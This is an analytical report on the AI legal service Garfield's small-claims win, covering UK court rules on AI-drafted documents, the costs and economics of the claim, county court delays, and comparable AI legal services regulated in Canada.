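In January 2025, the Civil Justice Council decided to look at AI in court documents, according to its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Sir Colin Birss, who had earlier praised AI technology like Garfield's and later sat on the *Mazur* appeal, chaired the working group. Its interim report came out on 17 February 2026, while Taquidir was waiting for her hearing.

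The group saw no need for lawyers to declare that AI had helped with particulars of claim, as long as the document named the legal representative taking professional responsibility for it. A declaration would raise awkward questions about which uses count, now that AI is part of so many legal tools, and could cause delay. The group reserved its proposed declaration, that AI had not generated the content, for trial witness statements.

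The difference is sensible because everybody expects a lawyer to have shaped the particulars, which set out a party's case, while a witness statement is evidence whose value depends on its coming from the witness. The group also worried that a statement prepared with AI could mislead if there were no requirement to keep notes or recordings of the interview.

The council reported that the consultation produced broad agreement on particulars but disagreement on witness statements. Reed Smith's *A I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement* dates the council's update to 30 June. Some of the concerns were not new, since human lawyers can also embellish a witness's account, and the group considered whether cross-examination and signed statements of truth were enough protection.

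It decided that they were not. The final report, published at the end of October 2026, recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The declaration concerns the tool's effect on the evidence, so using AI to transcribe an interview should still be acceptable. Expert witnesses could use AI for content but would have to disclose that use in enough detail for the other side to test it.

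The Civil Justice Council made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The council rejected general duties on lawyers to declare AI use in particulars and skeleton arguments and to name the tools they used. It asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, to draft a new practice direction. It also called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers, who were outside the group's remit.

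These are recommendations, not yet rules. If the committee adopts them, Garfield could keep drafting particulars under a named solicitor's responsibility. Its witness statements would be a problem, because software that generates the questions and writes the prose has almost certainly influenced the content. It is unclear whether the new practice direction would cover small claims. The interim proposal would have changed Part 32, which mostly does not apply to them. An exemption would spare small claimants a rule designed for people with lawyers, but it would also leave the least experienced witnesses without the rule's protection.

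### Why courts insist on checking

Judges have practical reasons to want a human check, because a judge with a full list of hearings can't look up every authority or trace every factual claim to its source. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case that the council's interim report quotes, Dame Victoria Sharp said that justice cannot work unless judges can trust the lawyers in front of them "without question". If a lawyer gives the court false material, the judge can respond with anything from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

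In *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 High Court case, the large law firm Pinsent Masons misled the court because it relied on search results from an AI system. Slaughter and May report that the firm then referred itself to the SRA. VinciWorks, apparently describing the same incident, says the system was internal and the results were inaccurate. Legal Cheek dates the court's criticism to May, the month of Taquidir's hearing.

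*Munir*, decided earlier in 2026 by the immigration and asylum chamber of the Upper Tribunal, arose from incorrect citations in two cases. The tribunal told lawyers to check AI-produced work rigorously and warned that those who failed to supervise the use of AI properly would probably face referral to the SRA. It also said that lawyers who upload confidential documents to open-source AI tools should expect a referral to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

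In the extradition case *Tobosaru*, the Crown Prosecution Service also cited legal authorities that did not exist, according to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026). The High Court still upheld the extradition orders.

Garfield's ban on proposing case law should prevent a mistake like the one in *Tobosaru*, but false facts are the bigger danger in a debt claim. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, whereas only the people who were there can tell if a statement gets a conversation in a bar slightly wrong.

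Pinsent Masons also had plenty of qualified people, yet the false material still reached the judge. The case supports the courts' demand for checking, but also shows that employing lawyers does not guarantee that anyone checks the documents.

### Could a reviewer make things worse?

Young's argument that a human reviewer may become a risk has some merit, because a tired solicitor can change a correct date to a wrong one, delete a sentence that the claim needs or delay a document past its deadline. Whether review helps depends on how many mistakes the software makes, how many the reviewer catches and how many he adds.

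Suppose the software makes a serious mistake in 4 of every 100 documents, and a reviewer catches half of them but adds a new mistake to 1 document in 100. Review then reduces the number of faulty documents from 4 to about 3. If the software improves to 1 serious mistake per 100 documents, the same review raises the total from 1 to 1.5, because it removes half a mistake on average and adds one. With these invented figures, review does more harm than good once the software's error rate falls below 2 in 100.

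Garfield may be near that point or far from it. Young gave Thomas no figures and said only that lawyers rarely change what the software produces. That could be because the software is excellent, or because a reviewer who has read two hundred good letters in a row has stopped paying attention.

In August 2025 Young had a higher opinion of review. He told the American Arbitration Association that a law firm's draft often passes from a junior lawyer to a senior one and then to a partner, and that the final version can look very different from the first. He said AI legal products should go through a similar process of review and polishing. He may have changed his mind because the software improved over the next eight months. He may also have been thinking of the cost, since a firm that charges a few pounds for a letter can't afford to have a solicitor spend half an hour on it.

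The arithmetic also leaves out some of the benefits of review. A reviewer who finds a faulty rule may protect many clients, while his own slip damages only one claim. The firm can also reduce the harm a reviewer does by letting him flag problems but not rewrite the text. Li did roughly this when he found the wrong interest figure and asked Garfield to correct it. That one correction is weak evidence that review helps, but it is the only publicly known result of a lawyer's check in the case.

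For routine letters on undisputed debts, Young's argument may well be right already, and checking a sample would probably be enough. The argument is much weaker for witness statements in contested cases. Mistakes there are harder to spot and matter more, and the software doesn't have a long record because few claims get that far. Garfield could test the argument cheaply by planting known errors in a batch of old documents, then counting how many its reviewers find and how many new ones they introduce.

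## What the claim cost and what it returned

Most reports give a single figure for the cost of Taquidir's victory, about £400. HRD wrongly called this her "total legal bill". Computer Weekly described it as "Garfield AI fees", and The Lawyer Portal put it at £400 "plus disbursements", meaning what a law firm pays other people on a client's behalf. These usually include court fees and a barrister's fee. With those included, her case cost up to about £2,200.

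### What the £400 bought

Taquidir paid Garfield for each document separately. According to China Newsweek, the cheapest document cost £7 and none cost more than £100. The early letters and issuing the claim cost less than £60 at Garfield's list prices, although Foot Anstey wrote as if they accounted for the whole £400 she paid. The remaining £340 or so probably paid for the response to the defence and counterclaim, the directions questionnaire, four witness statements and the bundle, at an average of just under £50 each.

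### The court fees

The government's guide for that period, *Civil court fees (EX50)*, confirms the £455 that Taquidir reportedly paid to issue the claim. Both the guide and the fuller list, *EX50A civil and family court fees April 25* (2025), put the hearing fee at £346, not the reported £345, so the total was £801.

The issue fee depends on the debt plus interest, and a claim for exactly £5,000 costs £205 to issue. If Taquidir's original debt was £5,000, asking for interest cost her an extra £250 up front. At the 12% rate assumed earlier, a £5,000 debt takes five months to earn that much interest. Her debt was older than that, so asking for interest made sense, but someone with a newer debt and a doubtful case might do better to leave it out.

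The claimant also pays the hearing fee. If she misses the deadline without applying for help with the fee, the court strikes out her claim. If the parties settle before the fee is due, she doesn't have to pay it. The defendant would have paid £80 to bring a £1,500 counterclaim.

### The barrister's fee

Li told China Newsweek that he charged less than £1,000 for two days of preparation and three hours in court. His usual rate is £200 an hour. If the two days came to sixteen hours, his full fee would have been £3,800 and the discount roughly three quarters.

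No published account says who paid the barrister. Garfield instructed him, but a law firm normally passes the barrister's bill to the client. Young told Legal Futures that Taquidir "could not afford to pay lawyers", though she may have been able to afford one discounted fee at the end.

Legal Cheek's readers knew only about the £400, and several doubted that it could cover a barrister. One argued that either Garfield was paying the barrister itself, which "isn't really a viable business model", or it had found barristers willing to work "for peanuts". Li's figure makes the first explanation unnecessary, but the second objection is still partly valid. A junior barrister may accept a low fee for the chance to run a trial alone, especially one likely to attract publicity, but it would be harder to find such barristers for hundreds of trials. Young said on Litigating AI that Garfield planned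 to offer clients a junior barrister for the hearing, but he gave no price.

### Paying by the stage

Garfield's prices start at £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a letter before claim, both before VAT, according to its entry in Xero's app store. PYMNTS reports that filing a claim form costs at least £50. Garfield takes no percentage of the debt and charges no subscription.

Jenifer Swallow, a lawyer who used to run LawtechUK, found this pricing more interesting than the technology. She said in Legal IT Insider's *Comment* that even conveyancers, whose clients are very cost-conscious, had not managed to sell legal work by the unit like this.

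Clients can stop after any stage, so most never pay for a trial. The user who recovered £7,000 in four minutes was probably Mayer Brown, a transport consultancy (not the law firm of that name). It paid £7.50 for its letter, according to Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery*. The letter would cost £9 with VAT, so sending it is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 780 chance of recovering £7,000 that would otherwise go unpaid.

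Young said on Litigating AI that, wherever possible, Garfield charges no more for a stage than the court lets a winner recover for it. A successful client should therefore get back "the majority" of what they paid Garfield, if the debtor is solvent. This is realistic when the debtor doesn't contest the claim. Overdales' *Our Services* describes a similar arrangement. In uncontested cases, the debt-recovery firm charges only the fixed costs the court allows at each stage and adds them to the debt. By contrast, QualitySolicitors' *Debt recovery price guide* warns clients that its fees exceed the "modest fixed costs" the court allows, and that they cannot reclaim the VAT from the debtor.

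Young's promise is much weaker for a case like Taquidir's. Most of her £400 probably went on work done after the claim was issued, which the winner normally has to pay for under the small claims costs rule. The app store entry describes Garfield's fees as "recoverable if you win", which is too simple for a contested claim.

### What a solicitor would have charged

China Newsweek puts the cost of a solicitor at £1,500 to £3,000. Published price lists suggest this is about right for an undisputed debt between £5,001 and £10,000. Tees Law's *Debt recovery up to £100,000* quotes £1,250 plus VAT for this work, and Max Engel's *Court Claims* quotes £2,000 plus VAT, but QualitySolicitors charges £600.

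Taquidir's debt was disputed, which makes legal fees higher. The Lawyer Portal estimates about £2,500 for the claim form and particulars alone, against £750 if the debt is undisputed. Fraser Dawbarns' *Debt Recovery (Up to £100,000)* gives £8,000 to £20,000 plus VAT as the usual cost of a contested case up to and including trial, excluding any counterclaim. That range covers debts far larger than hers, so a small claim should fall towards the bottom of it or below. But even if she won, a cost of £8,000 would have left her worse off than not suing.

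Garfield advertises itself as about ten times cheaper than a traditional law firm. This is fair for a letter before claim, which The Lawyer Portal says costs £50 to £250 from a solicitor. Garfield's £400 for the whole case was about four to seven times cheaper than the range China Newsweek gives. The saving on Taquidir's total bill was proportionally smaller, because she would have had to pay the court and the barrister anyway.

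### The break-even calculation

The table compares several ways of bringing a £7,000 claim. It uses China Newsweek's range for the solicitor, which is probably too low for a contested case. For the barrister, £1,000 is the most Li can have charged, and £3,800 is the estimate at his full hourly rate.

| Route | Preparation | Barrister | Court fees | Lost after a defeat | Left after a win | Break-even chance of winning |
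|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | £0 | £0 | £801 | £801 | £7,000 | 10% |
| Garfield, client speaks for herself | £400 | £0 | £801 | £1,201 | £6,600 | 15% |
| Garfield and discounted barrister | £400 | £1,000 | £801 | £2,201 | £5,600 | 28% |
| Garfield and full-price barrister | £400 | £3,800 | £801 | £5,001 | £2,800 | 64% |
| Cheaper solicitor and discounted barrister | £1,500 | £1,000 | £801 | £3,301 | £4,500 | 42% |
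| Dearer solicitor and discounted barrister | £3,000 | £1,000 | £801 | £4,801 | £3,000 | 62% |
| Dearer solicitor and full-price barrister | £3,000 | £3,800 | £801 | £7,601 | £200 | 97% |

The calculation assumes that the claimant wins everything or nothing, and that a losing defendant pays the judgment in full. A claimant who wins gets her court fees back, but nothing for preparation or the barrister. The calculation leaves out VAT, the small fixed sum for issuing the claim, the value of the claimant's time and any counterclaim.

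On Taquidir's route, a win leaves her £5,600 better off and a defeat leaves her £2,201 worse off, a difference of £7,801. Suing makes her money on average if her chance of winning is above 28% (£2,201 divided by £7,801).

Using Garfield instead of a solicitor makes a large difference. With the same discounted barrister, a claimant who uses a solicitor needs a 42% to 62% chance of winning. But the barrister's fee matters even more. At Li's full rate, a Garfield client needs a 64% chance, which is more than a claimant with a £3,000 solicitor and a discounted barrister needs.

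Suing alone costs least, but the table assumes the same chance of winning however much help a claimant gets. Better court papers should raise that chance. By the same arithmetic, Garfield's £400 is worth paying if it improves a claimant's chance by about 5 percentage points, and a £1,000 barrister is worth hiring if he improves it by about 13. Nobody has measured either effect, but five points seems a modest improvement to expect for someone who would otherwise prepare all the papers alone.

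Because of the counterclaim, Taquidir would have owed another £1,500, plus the defendant's £80 court fee, if she had lost on both claims. If defeat is taken to mean that outcome, she needed about a 40% chance of winning to break even, up from 28%. The larger possible loss also made a barrister slightly better value.

The defendant's spending is harder to justify. At the same prices, a solicitor and a discounted barrister would have cost him £2,500 to £4,000, which he could not normally recover even if he won. Hiring them was worth the money only if it raised his chance of winning by roughly 27 to 43 percentage points. He may have cared about more than money, or expected Taquidir to give up.

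The table adds the court fees to the £7,000, but the reported figure may already include them. If so, she would have £4,799 left after paying everyone, slightly less than the £5,000 she was originally owed.

### Collecting the money

A judgment establishes that the debtor owes the money, but the court does not collect it automatically. If the debtor doesn't pay, the creditor has to choose a method of enforcement and pay another fee. The Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees* announced small increases for 13 July 2026, and the government updated its full list, *Fees in the civil and family courts* (2016), that day. The increases did not affect the fees for issuing a money claim or for a small claims hearing.

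| Method | What it does | Fee before 13 July 2026 | Fee since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to attend court for questioning | Makes the debtor disclose income and assets | £67 | £69 |
| Warrant of control | Sends County Court bailiffs to take goods or payment | £94 | £96 |
| Writ of control | Sends High Court enforcement officers to do the same | £80 | £82 |
| Third-party debt order | Takes money that someone else holds for the debtor, usually a bank | £135 | £139 |
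| Charging order | Secures the debt against the debtor's property | £135 | £139 |
| Attachment of earnings | Makes an employer deduct instalments from the debtor's wages | £135 | £139 |

The right method depends on what the debtor has. Attachment of earnings works only against an employed person, so it can't be used against a company. A charging order is safe but may be slow, because the creditor may have to wait for the debtor to sell the property. For a judgment as large as Taquidir's, a creditor who wants goods seized normally has to use a High Court writ instead of a County Court warrant.

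A creditor who knows little about the debtor's finances might first pay £69 to have the debtor questioned, then £139 to apply for a third-party debt order. The court normally adds these fees to the debt, so the creditor loses the £208 only if the debtor doesn't pay.

The break-even percentages in the table are the combined chance of winning and then getting paid. If Taquidir had thought she had only an even chance of collecting the money after winning, she would have needed a 56% chance of winning to break even, twice the figure in the table.

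No published account confirms that Taquidir has received her money. HRD wrote that she "recovered her £7,000" in full, and Legal Cheek also used the word "recover", but neither mentions a payment. The Law Gazette more cautiously called the £7,000 an "award". China Newsweek published its interview with her on 8 August, almost seven weeks after Garfield announced the win, and did not say whether the defendant had paid.

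## What the result means for people with small claims

Young called the win "a landmark moment" for access to justice and for his firm. He argues that people write off good debts because the cost, time and stress of suing outweigh the money owed. Taquidir told Legal Futures she had felt that recovering her fees could be too stressful, expensive and time-consuming. The small claims costs rule makes Young's argument plausible. He thinks time matters even more than price, because a business owner can often earn more by working than by chasing an invoice. It is much harder to say how many people are in this position.

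### How much debt goes uncollected

Young's figures vary a lot. In August 2025 he told the American Arbitration Association that between £6 billion and more than £23 billion of small debts go uncollected each year. On Litigating AI he gave a range of £6 billion to £30–50 billion, but he included invoices that customers pay slowly and debtors who hold out for a discount, so some of that money eventually reaches the creditor.

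He did not name the studies he relied on, but two surveys from 2016 match the ends of his range. *£5.8bn in debt written off by UK small businesses last year* (Williams, 2016) reported an estimate by the insurer Direct Line for Business. *Three quarters of SMEs forced to write off debts* (Alternative Credit Investor, 2016) reported an estimate of £50 billion a year by the lender Amicus Commercial Finance.

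The two surveys give different estimates of how common bad debts are. Direct Line found that 19% of small businesses had written off debts, losing £31,330 each on average, which implies that about 185,000 businesses were affected. Amicus put the share at three quarters and the average loss at £11,700, which implies more than four million. Both surveys are now ten years old, and both companies had something to sell to businesses worried about unpaid invoices.

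*Late Payments Research* (Behrens, Jain and colleagues, 2025), produced for the government by the consultancy London Economics, is the best recent research. It surveyed 1,455 businesses and estimated that customers owe UK businesses £26 billion in late payments at any given time, with a likely range of £18 billion to £36 billion. Although this figure falls within Young's range, it can't confirm his estimates, because it measures the amount outstanding, not the amount lost in a year, and includes invoices with payment terms of more than 60 days even if the customer has not missed a deadline.

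Commercial estimates of late payment are even higher. ByteStart's *UK small businesses still owed £70bn in late payments, says Hiscox report* gives an insurer's figure of £70.4 billion, which equals an average of £12,357 a year multiplied by 5.7 million small businesses. City AM's *Small businesses ‘held back’ by £112bn of late payments* reports £112 billion, from research that the software company Sage commissioned.

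Nobody seems to have measured the debts that matter most to Young's argument: valid debts under £10,000, owed by people who could pay, and abandoned because suing is too much trouble. The Direct Line survey allows a rough guess, because businesses gave their reasons for giving up. In 29% of cases the customer was insolvent, and in another 17% the business thought the customer could not afford to pay. Software can't do much about either. Another 11% of cases were abandoned for lack of time, 11% for lack of money to chase the debt, and 3% because the business didn't know how to reclaim it. If those three reasons also accounted for 25% of the money, software like Garfield's might have helped with about £1.5 billion of the £5.8 billion. That is only about a quarter of Young's lowest figure, and some of those debts would have been too large for the small claims track.

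The 3% may understate how many people find the courts confusing. The Gazette's *SMEs wrote off nearly 6 billion pounds of debt in 2015* reports that nearly two thirds of the owners and managers in the same survey were unsure of the purpose of an N1, the standard form for starting a claim.

Behrens and colleagues provide better support for Young's point about time. Businesses with fewer than ten employees that had trouble with late payment spent an average of 75 hours a year chasing it. They were owed £9,214 on average, which is within the small claims limit even if a single customer owed all of it. Among businesses of all sizes, 28% had been affected by late payment in the past year, and 8% had started legal proceedings against a customer. So roughly seven in ten affected businesses did not sue. Some will have been paid after a phone call and others will have given up, but the survey doesn't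 separate the two.

### Garfield's first 600 claims

When it announced Taquidir's win, Garfield said that users had started more than 600 claims and that it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 in just over a year. That is about £833 per claim started.

The average is a poor guide to what a typical user can expect, because the claims ranged from about £30 to £10,000 and Garfield has not published a success rate. The published figures are consistent with any success rate from about 8% to 100%. Fifty successful claims of £10,000 each would account for the whole £500,000, even if the other 550 had brought in nothing. Equally, all 600 claims could have succeeded, for an average of £833.

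It is also unclear what "resolved" means. It might include a £5,000 debt that the creditor settled for £3,000, or one she dropped after the debtor produced proof of payment. Claims still in progress when Garfield added up the total would have contributed nothing yet, which makes the average look worse than it should.

Almost all of these claims ended or stalled before a hearing. Young said on Litigating AI that many of the firm's letters had been enough to get the debtor to pay. Sending those letters is probably the most useful thing Garfield does for most users. But some of those debtors would have paid after one more free reminder, and nobody can tell how many without a comparison group. The saving is also modest for very small debts, because a £9 letter costs nearly a third of a £30 invoice.

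The 600 claims came from fewer than 600 users. Young said people typically try the software on one to three debts and then add many more, sometimes going back six years. Some businesses had collected tens of thousands of pounds within the first few months, so a few of them may account for a large part of the total. His customers include plumbers and electricians, but also doctors, accountants and large companies with finance departments. He told the American Arbitration Association that "a sizable chunk" were law firms, which used it for their own debts or their clients'. A law firm benefits from collecting its bills more cheaply, but it could already use the courts.

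Garfield still handles very few claims compared with the courts. *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the County Court received 571,250 new claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since the Ministry of Justice began publishing quarterly statistics in 2009. Monthly data from HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts, add up to about 2.04 million civil claims in the year to June 2026. Even if every Garfield claim had reached court, they would have made up about three in every 10,000 of these.

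The Small Business Commissioner's office, a public service that helps small businesses in disputes with larger customers, has recovered more than Garfield. It recovered over £1.5 million in 2025–26 on a budget of £1.23 million. The commissioner says the government has also announced a 60-day cap on the payment terms that large firms can impose on smaller suppliers, and compulsory interest on late payments. These rules could prevent far more late payment than Garfield is likely to collect, but they would not have helped Taquidir much, because her client denied owing her anything.

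### Debtors without lawyers

Garfield acts only for people who say they are owed money. If it makes suing cheap, debtors will face more claims, with better paperwork. Some debtors will be private individuals, such as a plumber's customers or a doctor's patients. A person who disputes a £900 bill would, like Taquidir, find a solicitor too expensive.

Young does not appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest he came was on the American Arbitration Association's podcast, where he said that people without lawyers bring poorly prepared cases to overworked judges, take up a lot of court time and may not get the justice they deserve. By the same reasoning, clear papers should help the defendant too, because they are easier to answer than a rambling claim. If the particulars of claim state which invoice is allegedly unpaid, when it fell due and how the claimant calculated the interest,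 a defendant can see that she paid that invoice in March.

That only helps debtors who respond, and most don't. The courts made 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026, 94% of them by default. In a default case no judge tests whether the debt is real, so a well-drafted claim for money that nobody owes can succeed if the defendant has moved house and never sees the claim. If she doesn't pay within a month, the judgment normally stays on a public register for six years and makes it harder for her to borrow.

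A better reply than Young's is that debtors already face automated creditors. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* attributes changes in claim numbers largely to bulk users, the organisations that issue claims in large batches. Garfield gives a self-employed plumber some of the efficiency that a parking company has had for years. This makes the system fairer between large and small creditors, but it doesn't help debtors. On Litigating AI, Young talked about extending the software to "other types of claimants". A debtor can ask a chatbot to draft a defence, but no regulated firm will be responsible for it.

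Garfield may also contact debtors more often in future. In August 2025 Young said that the software would be able to send text messages and make automated phone calls within a couple of months, with controls to stop this becoming a nuisance. It is unclear whether Garfield has introduced the calls. Young thinks that some debtors find it psychologically hard to face a debt and need encouragement to respond. A text message could help a debtor by prompting her to reply before a default judgment, but someone with eight creditors all using similar software would probably find the messages less welcome.

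### Delays in the County Court

More claims could also mean longer waits in the county court, which was already struggling. New Law Journal's *Full review of county court rejected* summarises the findings of the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Work of the County Court* (July 2025). The MPs described a "dysfunctional" system with leaky roofs, rats, incompatible IT systems and unanswered phone calls, in which small claims took an average of 50 weeks to reach trial. They also blamed the centralisation of court administration, which they said had a "devastating impact on the delivery of justice", as quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *The House of Commons Justice Committee* (2025).

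Ministers refused the committee's request for an urgent, comprehensive review by spring 2026. The Ministry of Justice pointed instead to the recruitment of up to 1,000 judges and tribunal members and to funding for 74,300 days of civil hearings in 2025–26, according to Carey in *Root and branch review urgently needed to fix delays*. The MPs had also asked the ministry to consult on using AI to improve the court's own performance and to report by the end of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *MPs demand complete overhaul of “dysfunctional” county courts*.

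Waits then fell for a while, and the median small claim took 36.1 weeks to reach trial in the last quarter of 2025, over six weeks less than a year earlier. The Law Gazette noted that some of the improvement could be due to courts handling more simple money claims and fewer complicated ones. The median rose to 37.6 weeks in early 2026 (Legal Futures, *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*, 2026) and then to 41 weeks between April and June, slightly worse than a year before. The mean, which a few very slow cases can raise, was 48.5 weeks, while Taquidir waited only about six months.

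Claims rose by 11% in a year, probably not because of AI. The ministry thought the likely cause was a rise in claims over parking on private land, which fits the 21% increase in claims under £500. Defended claims rose by 15% to 82,000, while trials fell by 10% to 12,000, the Law Gazette reported.

These figures also suggest that Young underestimated how often defendants contest claims. He said 2% to 5%, but 82,000 defended claims against 571,250 new ones is about 14%. He may have been thinking of claims that reach a hearing, which are about 3% of cases according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *County Courts*.

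Hearings take up far more of a judge's time than undefended claims, so the effect of cheap claims on delays depends mostly on how many reach a hearing. If software like Garfield's led to 100,000 extra claims a year and 3% went to a hearing, there would be 3,000 more hearings, about 6% on top of the 48,743 trials held in 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025). If each lasted three hours, as Taquidir's did, and judges sat for five hours a day, they would take up 1,800 days, or about 2.4% of the sitting days that the government funded. The court could probably cope with that, but not with a million extra claims of the same kind, which would need nearly a quarter of its sitting days.

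Compulsory mediation reduces the number of small claims that go to trial. HMCTS recorded about 80,000 small claims mediations in the year to June 2026, of which 28%, or more than 22,000, settled. The rate was 52.5% under the old voluntary scheme, but one would expect it to fall when people who don't want to settle have to attend.

### Signs of AI in the claim figures

Courts don't routinely count claims that people prepared with AI, so any rise in these claims has to be inferred from other numbers, most of which have a simpler explanation. The record number of County Court claims is weak evidence of a rise because bulk users file so many of them.

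In the employment tribunals, where many people represent themselves, the backlog grew by 57% in a year, from 50,495 cases in July 2025 to 79,336 in July 2026. Over those twelve months the tribunals received about 57,000 new cases and finished only about 28,000. Chatbots may have contributed to the rise in monthly new cases, from 4,350 in July 2025 to 5,262 in July 2026. But the backlog would have grown quickly even if new cases had stayed at the July 2025 level, because the tribunals were finishing so few.

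Judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is a slightly better place to look for an effect of AI, because parking companies can't be the cause of an increase there. There were 1,328 applications between April and June 2026, up 42% on the previous year. Applications outside immigration and asylum were at their highest since quarterly reporting for them began in 2007. AI may be part of the reason, because a chatbot makes it much easier to draft a challenge to a council's decision, but changes in policy can also lead to many more challenges. Someone would have to read a sample of the applications, or ask the people who wrote them, to find out whether AI contributed.

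### Judgments that go unpaid

A cheaper route to judgment is worth less if the debtor never pays. The headline court statistics count judgments, not payments, and there appears to be no current official figure for the share that go unpaid. The Ministry of Justice counted 1,091,032 County Court judgments in 2024, so if even a fifth went unpaid, creditors would be left with more than 200,000 unpaid judgments.

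The best clue is again the Direct Line survey, in which 46% of write-offs involved a customer who was insolvent or seemed unable to pay. Businesses will have chosen not to sue some of these customers, so the share among judgments should be lower. But a debtor who ignores a letter, a claim form and a judgment is unlikely to pay. Garfield's Companies House check can warn creditors about insolvent companies, but Young described a link to the Land Registry, which would show whether a debtor owns property, only as a future step.

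### More work for lawyers, or less

Young told Legal Futures that the case disproved the idea that AI takes work away from lawyers. Without Garfield, he said, the case "would not have existed", and it produced work for the defendant's solicitors, his barrister and Li.

Taquidir probably would not have hired a solicitor, but she could have sued on her own, and the defendant might well still have hired his lawyers. Creating work for lawyers is also an odd measure of success in a dispute over £7,000. On the earlier estimates, the two sides together may have paid between £3,900 and £5,400 for legal help, including Garfield's fee, and the defendant gained nothing from his share.

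Young's broader prediction is more convincing. He told the American Arbitration Association that lawyers turn away a huge amount of work because it is uneconomic, and that once software does the slow parts, people will pursue those cases and hire lawyers for the rest. Bridget McCormack, the association's president, guessed that lawyers serve only about 10% of the potential market. If she is even roughly right, there is room for much more legal work.

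Pranav Srivastava, a partner at the Indian law firm Phoenix Legal, by contrast told Thomas that the volume of "routine, process-driven work" will fall, and with it a steady source of billable hours. He expects some clients to use AI tools directly and never approach a law firm. Lundqvist predicted that AI providers would handle high-volume work while traditional firms keep the complex cases.

These predictions are compatible because they concern different lawyers. A junior barrister like Li may get more small trials, although they won't pay much at Li's discounted fee. A solicitor who recovers undisputed debts is in a worse position, since Garfield does the same work for much less. Some of Garfield's law firm customers have already adapted by using the software on their clients' debts, which Young said gives them a better margin. These firms keep the client but need fewer hours from junior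 lawyers.

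## How Canada and Australia responded

Canadian and Australian lawyers learned of Taquidir's win mainly from the trade press. Canadian Lawyer ran an article by Owens on 22 June, the day Garfield announced the result. The next day, Australasian Lawyer published another article by Owens with much of the same text. Robbie's report in Lawyers Weekly followed on 24 June and quoted Garfield's founders and Li, but no Australian regulator.

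These articles made the win sound more automated than the evidence supports. Owens told readers in both countries that Garfield prepared the papers with no human lawyer involved, which nobody outside the firm has established. NZ Lawyer's *An AI law firm just won its first court case*, from the same publisher, called the result "a regulated precedent, confirmed by a court". But a small claims decision does not bind other courts, and the judge did not comment on AI.

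No Canadian law society or judge appears to have responded publicly to the case, nor does any Australian regulator or judge. The closest to an official response is *AI law firm's win at trial signals shift for Queensland* (2026), an article in the Queensland Law Society's journal, QLS Proctor. It was more careful than the trade press, noting that nobody knows how much work human solicitors or paralegals did behind the scenes.

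### Why Canada has no Garfield

Owens wrote that no equivalent to Garfield is licensed in Canada. Each province regulates its own lawyers through a law society, so Canada has no single regulator like the SRA. The rules are also tighter than England's. According to the Law Society of Alberta, only its practising members can provide legal services in the province, and non-lawyers cannot own law firms. Long, the physicist who co-founded Garfield, therefore could not own a share of an ordinary Alberta firm.

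Ontario also bars unlicensed people from delivering legal services. In *The Competence Gap*, a prize essay published by the Canadian Bar Association, Lim (2026) argues that this ban adds to the shortage of help where licensed lawyers are too expensive or too far away. She wants the Law Society of Ontario to subsidise technology for small firms, which would keep lawyers in charge and lower their fees. She doesn't propose lifting the ban.

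Several Canadian provinces let some new services operate outside the normal rules, in programmes often called sandboxes. The regulator agrees not to enforce particular rules against a provider for a time, and the provider accepts supervision in return.

Ontario's version is called Access to Innovation. Applicants need not be lawyers, and successful ones can operate for an initial, renewable term (the Law Society of Ontario's *How to apply*). The Law Society's *Participating providers* lists eight services, which help with wills, property sales, immigration forms and company documents but don't run court cases. The programme has since admitted at least one service that calls itself AI-driven, Philer AI, which handles home purchases and sales for consumers (LegalTechTalk's *Philer AI Approved by Law Society of Ontario*).

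British Columbia issues "no-action" letters through an innovation sandbox. *B.C. law society authorizes two new projects through 'innovation sandbox'* (Burns, 2021) reported two early approvals, both for people offering employment law services alongside a law firm. A later letter, *Innovation Sandbox Proposal* (Avison, 2024), describes the scheme as one for services that meet an unmet need but would otherwise break the province's rules for lawyers. There is no sign that British Columbia has used it to admit an AI legal service.

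Alberta has gone furthest. The Law Society of Alberta's *Approved Sandbox Participants* shows that, before admitting an AI firm, the society had already waived rules for a clinic that helps people appeal against refusals of disability benefits. It let the clinic carry on business as a law firm and share fees with non-lawyers.

### DAVID, Alberta's AI "lawyer"

Painworth, a personal injury firm in Alberta, is the closest thing Canada has to Garfield, though Owens does not mention it. It first sold software to law firms, including a program that turns thousands of pages of medical records into a chronology. It then built DAVID, a chatbot that deals directly with injured people. DAVID took its first client in December 2025, six months before Owens's article.

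iNFOnews' *Better call DAVID?* (2026), a Canadian Press report, describes a call. The chatbot answers before the first ring has finished, asks about the accident, suggests what a claim might achieve and asks for a fee. Angela Lee, a law professor at the University of Alberta, told the agency that the Law Society of Alberta had waived two rules for Painworth, the ban on non-lawyers owning a firm and the ban on unauthorised practice.

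Painworth's co-founder Michael Zouhri told Global News (*Alberta startup launches AI 'lawyer' for personal injury claims*, 2026) that the company now had permission to operate as a law firm "even though we're non-lawyers". But the Law Society of Alberta says it does not approve sandbox applications in which non-lawyers would give legal advice. The two statements are consistent only if a human lawyer is responsible for the advice. Zouhri says one of the firm's three lawyers oversees each client's file, makes the final decisions and could lose their licence over them.

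The rules on human review are clearer for DAVID than for Garfield. According to Zouhri, the regulator requires a human lawyer on every file Painworth takes on, whereas the SRA has not said publicly how much review it expects from Garfield. But Painworth is less established. Its permission covers only Alberta and depends on an agreement that the regulator can end. By late February 2026, none of its cases had reached a trial or a final settlement, though Zouhri says injury claims typically take about five years.

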